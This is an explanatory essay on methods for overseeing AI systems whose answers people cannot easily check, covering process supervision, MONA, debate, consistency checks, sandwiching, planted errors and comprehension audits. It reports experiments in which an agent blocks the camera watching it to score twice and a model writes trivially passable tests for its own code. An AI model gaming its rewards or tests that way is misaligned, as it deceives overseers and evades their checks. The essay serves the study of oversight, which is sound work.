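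In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two approaches on grade-school maths. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the reasoning behind the right ones.

| What the language model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Range, depending on the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
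| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1%–22.8% |
| Worked solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6%–8.3% |
| Worked solutions, then feedback on each step | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5%–7.1% |

The final answers were about equally good in the first two rows, but the model that learned only from final answers reached them by faulty reasoning much more often. This matters when nobody can check the answer and an overseer can judge only the reasoning. In the last column, the low figure counts only errors that both raters saw and the high figure counts errors that either of them saw, so the gap shows how much the raters disagreed. Overseers will probably disagree more about export policy than these raters did about school maths.

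Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to score solutions, using only the final answers as labels. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the individual steps than with the labels it had learned from. So results on checkable problems may help train a model to judge reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in newer models, which learned to find the first wrong step in a solution although their training rewarded only the overall verdict. The gains were smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, when the models judged the work of AI agents. Agents often fail by leaving something out, as bad policy advice can, so there may be no wrong step to find.

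Checking each reasoning step as well as rewarding correct answers seems to help. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding step checks improved first-attempt success by 4–5% on problems harder than the training ones. But a person or another model has to do the checking. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), another AI model did it, and the trained model often began to write as if it were thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that the judge was rewarding a careful-sounding style instead of correct facts.

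### Approval before the results are in

An agent's steps can each look harmless while together they amount to reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem, which the forum essay *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats as a newer name for the same basic idea. Training normally reinforces an action according to everything that follows from it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion, given before anyone sees the consequences:

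ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

In one test of MONA, an agent in a simple grid game is supposed to score once, but it can score twice if it first blocks the camera that watches it. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, but ordinary training reinforces it because it leads to two points instead of one. Under MONA, those later points don't count towards the earlier step, and an overseer who sees no good reason to block the camera won't approve of it.

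In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software, then the software itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did much better on good tests that the researchers had held back. The held-back tests make this result convincing, because comparing the models only by their scores on their own tests would have meant choosing the worse one.

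MONA doesn't help if a single step fools the overseer. It also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer understands, and cardiology suggests that this loss could be large. The slurring that doctors can see in lead aVL predicts sudden death far less well than the whole network does, so a hospital that accepted only the readings its doctors could follow would lose most of the benefit. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose mistakes could be very dangerous, but they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

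### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins. Proponents hope that lying is a losing strategy when an equally capable opponent can expose it.

Most experiments on debate have measured how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believed everything would do well on this measure, because current models usually tell the truth. They measure how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

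advantage of truth = ln(*p*) − ln(*q*)

Here *p* is the judge's confidence in the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *q* is the judge's confidence in the false answer after an AI has argued for that. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. The judge who believes everything has a *p* and *q* of 1, so the advantage is zero, as it should be for a judge who offers no protection.

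One experiment tested several methods on 100 grade-school maths questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage, and the advantage grew when the debaters were more persuasive. Longer debates made no significant difference. The worst method was to let the judge question a single AI that had been told which answer to defend, and the judge would have done better to ignore that AI.

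This result is encouraging for debate, but the experiment was small and the judge was not a person. The AIs also lied only because the researchers told them to, and an AI with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently. School maths suits debate unusually well because an honest debater can point to the line where the calculation goes wrong, whereas an argument about an export ban may have no such line. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

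### Looking for contradictions

An overseer can sometimes show that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. If the AI gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by 10 points or more.

The same check would work on an ECG network. Suppose researchers record 100 patients twice, a minute apart. A heart's pumping ability hardly changes in a minute, so if the network flags one recording and clears the other, one of its answers is wrong. If this happens with 10 patients, at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the researchers know without doing any ultrasounds that the error rate is at least 5%.

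Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied such checks to chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge denied a defendant bail but granted it after they added a crime to the defendant's record.

The checks find only a minimum number of errors because an AI can be consistently wrong. A network that had learned to recognise older men would give the same answer to both recordings. In the diamond vault, an AI that always reported what a person watching the camera would believe might never contradict itself. Training an AI to pass consistency checks could therefore remove the contradictions without correcting the errors. Researchers can test the checks on questions with known answers to see whether contradictory answers are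 wrong more often than consistent ones.

### Specialists who rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial answers.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. Most of the replies will be "no". The researchers then count how often the AI chose something other than the option ruled out. With *K* options, and *q* as that share:

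estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose a specialist rules out one of four options and the AI avoids that option 90% of the time. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out, so if the specialist catches 10% of the AI's answers, about 30% are wrong. The AI's estimated accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Researchers need about 386 partial answers to measure that 70% as precisely as they could with 100 full ones. Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical benchmarks, among others, and also used the estimates to improve an AI system.

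Those benchmarks came with known answers. If an AI knows more than the specialists, they will sometimes rule out a correct option, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 four-option questions, 250 go to the specialist for the correct option, who wrongly rejects it 25 times. The other 750 go to specialists who rightly reject a wrong option. A perfect AI would choose the ruled-out option in 25 of these 775 cases, or 3.2%, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at only about 90%. Cardiologists would often make this mistake if they had to rule out structural heart disease from an ECG, as the comparison with EchoNext showed. The method also requires someone to list the options beforehand, with exactly one correct, so it doesn't suit open-ended advice.

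### Sandwiching

Researchers can test these methods on questions that experts can answer but most people can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. The ordinary people use an oversight method to try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from experts. The experts score the answers only after the ordinary people are satisfied with them and stop.

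Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version, in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. The questions came from specialised exams or concerned a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than people without it.

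That result looks better than the one for questioning a single AI in the debate experiment. One likely reason is that Bowman and colleagues' assistant was trying to help, while the other AI had to defend whichever answer it was given. Conversation may be a good way to supervise an AI that makes honest mistakes but a poor way to supervise one that aims to persuade. Each of Bowman and colleagues' results comes from only four people and 100 questions. On each task, they excluded a fifth person who did far better than the others without help, because the design requires participants who lack the necessary skill. They used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

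Sandwiching resembles validating a cheap medical test against a costly one, with the oversight method in the role of the ECG network and the experts in the role of the ultrasound. In both cases, researchers use the costly method until they know how often the cheap one is wrong, then rely on the cheap one alone. But a hospital can still order an ultrasound for any patient it is unsure about. When no expert can judge an AI's answer, there is no such fallback. The people using the oversight method therefore need to know when they have failed, so a sandwiching experiment should score their confidence as well as their answers.

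### Planting errors

Software testers and laboratories check their instruments with samples whose contents they know. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that review scientific work. The AI receives a correct set of laboratory results and, in a separate conversation, a copy with one fact changed. The correct set is necessary because a reviewer that objects to everything would find every planted error.

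In a small trial, the free version of ChatGPT noticed three of five planted errors when asked for a routine evaluation. It found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, but its corrected calculation for one of them was still wrong. It also raised some speculative doubts about the correct results. Five errors are far too few to estimate the detection rate reliably, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

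Lavinda also describes a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, who put one invented detail into each medical case and collected 5,400 answers from six AI models. With ordinary instructions, the models repeated the invented detail or built on it in 50% to 82.7% of answers.

Overseers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers have missed. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors and about 10 remain. If real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were about 100 and about 60 remain. People can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, so an estimate that assumes both are equally easy to find will usually be too low, especially when the AI that produced the work is more capable than the people planting the errors.

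### Checking whether anyone understands

AI already writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to company reports cited by Bodkin and colleagues. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Even if experts could understand each piece of this work, there may be too much for them to read.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, similar to oral examinations for a doctorate. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible must then explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team understands some key part, work on it stops until somebody does. After repeated failures, releases are suspended and affected ones are withdrawn.

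An audit tests people's understanding, so it can't establish that the research is right. A team can fully understand a mistaken experiment. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already understands. A team that built an ECG network could pass by explaining the network's data, training and threshold without knowing which features of the trace it uses.

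People who don't understand an experiment are unlikely to notice that an AI has cheated in it, and the threat of an audit gives them a reason to look. Bodkin and colleagues show that human review comments per line of code have declined in leading open-source AI projects. This is evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that audits would solve it. A company could test whether audits help by auditing randomly chosen projects and comparing how many serious faults later turn up in those projects and in the rest.

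### Proposals for superhuman medical AI

Medical researchers have begun to ask how they would recognise an AI that is better than any doctor. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies in which AI scored higher than physicians on diagnosis or treatment decisions. Most of these studies used simulated patients or tidy written cases. According to GMJ News (*Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns*, 2026), the comment calls for standardised tests, based on clinical tasks as complex as real care, before hospitals deploy such systems.

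Three of the eight studies also tested doctors who had the AI's help, and in all three these doctors scored lower than the AI alone. The gap was under one point in one study but 16 points in another, where doctors scored 74% alone and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Adding a human reviewer did not improve on the AI's answers with EchoNext either.

The comment's list of existing benchmarks shows how hard it will be to measure superhuman ability. SCT-Bench compares an AI's answers with an expert panel's, so an AI that noticed something the whole panel had missed would lose marks for it. In NOHARM, recommendations from 31 language models could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's results on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety.

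*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) recommends that benchmarks assess an agent's reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources as well as its final output. This would catch an agent that reached the right diagnosis by ordering every possible test. But if doctors grade the reasoning, they may give a low grade to sound reasoning they don't follow, which is also a weakness of SCT-Bench. It would be better to use a scan or a year of follow-up where either can settle the question, and to grade reasoning only where neither can.

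### From known answers to unknown ones

All of these methods depend on an assumption that a method which works on questions with known answers will also work on the others. Suppose people can check 60% of an AI's answers, and an oversight method gives the right verdict on 95% of those. If *v* is its unknown accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy is:

(0.60 × 0.95) + (0.40 × *v*) = 0.57 + 0.40*v*

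That is anywhere from 57% to 97%, and unlike the gap in EchoNext's data, this one can't be narrowed by testing a random sample.

There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. People can often check a question because it has a short, decisive argument, which also makes it easier to debate or to supervise step by step. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that the methods that do well in their experiments may do so only where a true answer is available. Performance can drop even when two questions look almost the same. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed medical exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning, but the accuracy of leading AI systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. The experiment tested AI systems and not their overseers,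 but it would be surprising if oversight methods held up much better.

Researchers can partly test the assumption by checking whether a method gets worse as questions get harder. Suppose it gives the right verdict on 96%, 92%, 84% and 68% of questions at four levels of difficulty. The error rate doubles at each level, although the average accuracy is 85%. If that continued, the method would be right only 36% of the time at the next level, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. The pattern might not continue, but the average is not a reliable way to predict accuracy on questions harder than those tested.

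A more realistic test uses questions that nobody can answer yet but whose answers will become known later. The overseers apply their method now, record their verdicts and their confidence, and wait for the answers. Unlike sandwiching, this includes questions that even the best experts can't answer. In a test with AI-ECG, which would suit this approach well, doctors could use debate or step-by-step reasoning to decide which of a network's flags to believe. Researchers could then scan every flagged patient, whatever the doctors had decided. If debate didn't help doctors tell true flags from false ones, that would be a strong reason not to rely on it for advice that no scan can check.
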